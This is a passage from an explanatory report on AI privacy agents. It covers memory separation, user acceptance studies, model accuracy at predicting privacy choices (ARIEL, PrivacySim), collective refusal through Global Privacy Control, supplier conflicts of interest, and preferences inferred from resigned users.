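2. Her phone stores the diabetes question in her health memory.
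3. When she asks about shoes, the assistant can read that request and her shopping memory. It asks for her health memory too.
4. The policy agent blocks the request under her rule. It offers to share only that she needs wide, cushioned shoes, for this one answer. She can approve this or continue without it.
5. The ledger lists the data behind the recommendation, so she can check that her diabetes question was not among them.

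The separation would be imperfect. If she asked for "running shoes for numb feet", she would put the health information into the shopping request herself. A question about what food to buy for a diabetic could belong to either context. Keeping the contexts apart might also lead to worse advice, since numbness could affect which shoes are safe for her.

The most serious gap is on the company's servers, because a phone can control which memories it sends but can't monitor what the company does with a chat once it arrives. Meng and colleagues would label undeclared processing "unknown" and still want independent audits. They also acknowledge that the ledger would itself be a sensitive record, and that frequent notices could bring back privacy fatigue.

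### Would people accept a privacy agent?

People like the idea of a privacy agent, but they disagree about how much it should do alone. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025) reports on focus groups with 11 experts and 26 potential users from a Dutch law faculty. Participants expected an agent to save time and make choices closer to their real preferences. But the users also wanted it to report regularly, let them override its decisions, and act only with their approval. Approving every decision would take much of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

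Some users were willing to pay for an agent and suggested monthly fees from €0.99 to €15, while the experts wanted a free service like public healthcare. Other users saw little need for an agent because making privacy choices by hand had never caused them trouble.

Americans in another study were more willing to delegate. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 people storyboards of nine possible agents. The three most popular would act with partial or full autonomy to manage data that people had already shared. One would adjust old posts whenever the user's preferences changed. Participants trusted AI more than themselves to do such work accurately.

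Each storyboard showed the problem being resolved, so the rankings mostly reflect what people would want from an agent that worked. The type of task may also explain some of the difference between the studies. An agent can usually restore an old photo it hid by mistake, but it can't take back a medical record it wrongly shared.

### How well can a model predict a person's choices?

Models predict a person's privacy choices fairly well from her earlier decisions about similar requests, but poorly from general information about her alone. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, tested this with survey answers about smart speakers from 500 people and about student data from 302 people. For each person, the model used 60 earlier answers to predict ten others.

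The ARIEL system looks for an earlier decision that implies the answer to a new request. For example, if a user let a bank have her full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that she would let it have part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier decision implies an answer, ARIEL asks her.

The table shows F1 scores with GPT-5. For approvals, for example, the score falls both when the model wrongly predicts one and when it misses a real one. A perfect score is 100%.

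| What the model used | Speakers: approvals | Speakers: refusals | Student data: approvals | Student data: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of privacy norms | 27.1% | 78.3% | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| The person's earlier answers | 79.0% | 90.6% | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| ARIEL, which may ask the person | 87.4% | 94.2% | 84.8% | 89.2% |

ARIEL passed 24% of the smart-speaker requests and 47% of the student-data requests back to the user. The scores imply that it decided about 8% of the remaining smart-speaker requests and about 13% of the remaining student-data requests wrongly.

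Most of ARIEL's advantage seems to come from how it determines when to ask the user. On the smart-speaker requests that ARIEL decided, GPT-5 scored 85.7% for approvals and 94.0% for refusals using only the earlier answers, almost as high as ARIEL. The test also excluded neutral answers, so it left out cases in which people had no clear preference, which a real agent would have to handle.

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine models on a harder task. They had to predict 1,000 people's answers about sharing data with AI systems from each person's background, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, without any earlier decisions of the same kind. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers, compared with 36.3% when it had no information about the person. These percentages are not comparable with ARIEL's, because most questions had four or five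 possible answers instead of two. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference, so newer models alone may not solve the problem.

Predicting why someone objects is also difficult. *PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used people's past comments on the technology forum Hacker News to predict which of 14 privacy concerns they would raise about a new story. Its average F1 score was 0.473, compared with 0.335 for a model with no information about the person.

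### Refusing together

One person who refuses to let an AI company train on her chats has almost no bargaining power, because they are a tiny share of the data the company holds. A large group might be able to demand better terms. A union could negotiate how an employer's software uses workers' data, which would suit the Danish office workers who could hardly refuse Workplace on their own. A data trust, an organisation that manages data rights for its members, could offer their chats to an AI company on certain conditions and withhold them if the company broke its agreement.

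GPC is a partial example of collective refusal. The coalition that launched it in 2020 included the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, digital rights campaigners, browser makers and two newspapers. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) lists a member of Consumer Reports among the technical standard's editors. No single user could have persuaded hundreds of thousands of websites to declare support for a common signal. But nobody negotiates on the users' behalf, so a company cannot win their agreement by offering better terms.

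California also has a state platform, opened in January 2026, that lets residents ask hundreds of data brokers (companies that trade in personal data) to delete their information with a single request. A similar platform could in principle send refusals to AI companies, though lawmakers would first have to give people a right to refuse the use of their data for training.

Users in the Dutch focus groups doubted that non-profit organisations had enough power or financial independence to provide a privacy agent. Such organisations may need less power if regulators enforce the refusals, as with Global Privacy Control (GPC). A group that negotiated terms would also have to settle disagreements among its members, since some would accept training on their data in return for a cheaper service and others would refuse it at any price.

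### Who controls the agent?

A company has a conflict of interest when it supplies the agent that is meant to restrain it. It could set weak defaults, word questions to encourage sharing, or use the agent to collect more data. For reasons like these, all the focus groups strongly distrusted big technology companies as suppliers.

The history of GPC partly supports this worry. Google depends heavily on advertising, and its Chrome browser has had no built-in GPC setting. *Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki, 2026) proposed adding one to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, three months after California passed its browser law. PPC Land also reports that the EU Council dropped binding signals after lobbying by Google. But advertising revenue may not be the whole explanation. Apple made other companies' apps ask before tracking, yet its Safari browser has had no GPC setting either.

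An independent supplier would avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but its agent could do little if AI companies refused to connect to it. Focus group participants worried that big companies would buy successful start-ups. Many trusted public bodies more, though some feared that a government could use the agent for surveillance. Some users eventually decided that commercial agents under EU oversight were the most realistic option.

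Users would not need to trust the supplier as much if the agent ran on their own devices, its code was public and outsiders could check its decisions. A legal duty of loyalty to users could cover what these measures missed.

### Would delegation make people more passive?

Experts in the focus groups feared that people would become too dependent on privacy agents. Someone who never makes a privacy choice may forget what she has allowed and fail to notice when her preferences change. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping some friction so that people still think about their choices.

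This objection is weaker for resigned users, who already accept most requests. Delegation could protect them better without making them less active. An occasional summary would let them reconsider without interrupting them every day.

Some participants doubted that an agent's agreement would count as the user's own consent under the GDPR. One solution would be to let the agent refuse automatically but require it to ask the user before agreeing to anything new. A refusal doesn't have to meet the conditions for valid consent, and GPC already signals only refusals. The agent still couldn't block uses of data that don't require consent, but it could object where the law gives the user the right to.

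### Preferences learned from resigned behaviour

A resigned user may accept data requests because refusing seems useless or takes too much effort, so an agent that learns from her clicks may wrongly infer that she likes sharing her data. An agent could remove almost all of the effort of refusing, so it should often refuse requests that she used to accept.

ARIEL's method could mistake reluctant consent for willingness and apply it to new requests. If a user had once reluctantly let a company read all her messages, the system could infer that she would let it read some of them for the same purpose. Its tests used people's opinions about which requests were acceptable, which are probably a better guide than clicks. But a resigned person might call a practice acceptable because she had stopped expecting anything better.

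The agent could avoid some of this by asking users directly, "If refusing worked and took no effort, would you still let this company train on your chats?" Focus group participants generally agreed that an agent should rely mainly on preferences users had set themselves.

One objection is that people often don't act on their stated attitudes. In *PrivacySim*, attitudes alone often predicted people's answers less well than their previous experience with AI did. But an agent for a resigned user should not aim to reproduce her behaviour, because she goes along with data collection she doesn't want. She may also accept because she wants what she gets in return, so the question should mention anything she would lose by refusing, such as her chat history.

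An agent could also give refusals more weight than acceptances, because refusing usually takes more effort and so is better evidence of what a person wants. A choice between two equally easy buttons should count for more than an acceptance on a banner that hid the option to refuse. If a user's history contained only easy acceptances, the agent could refuse by default and ask her once about any use that might benefit her.
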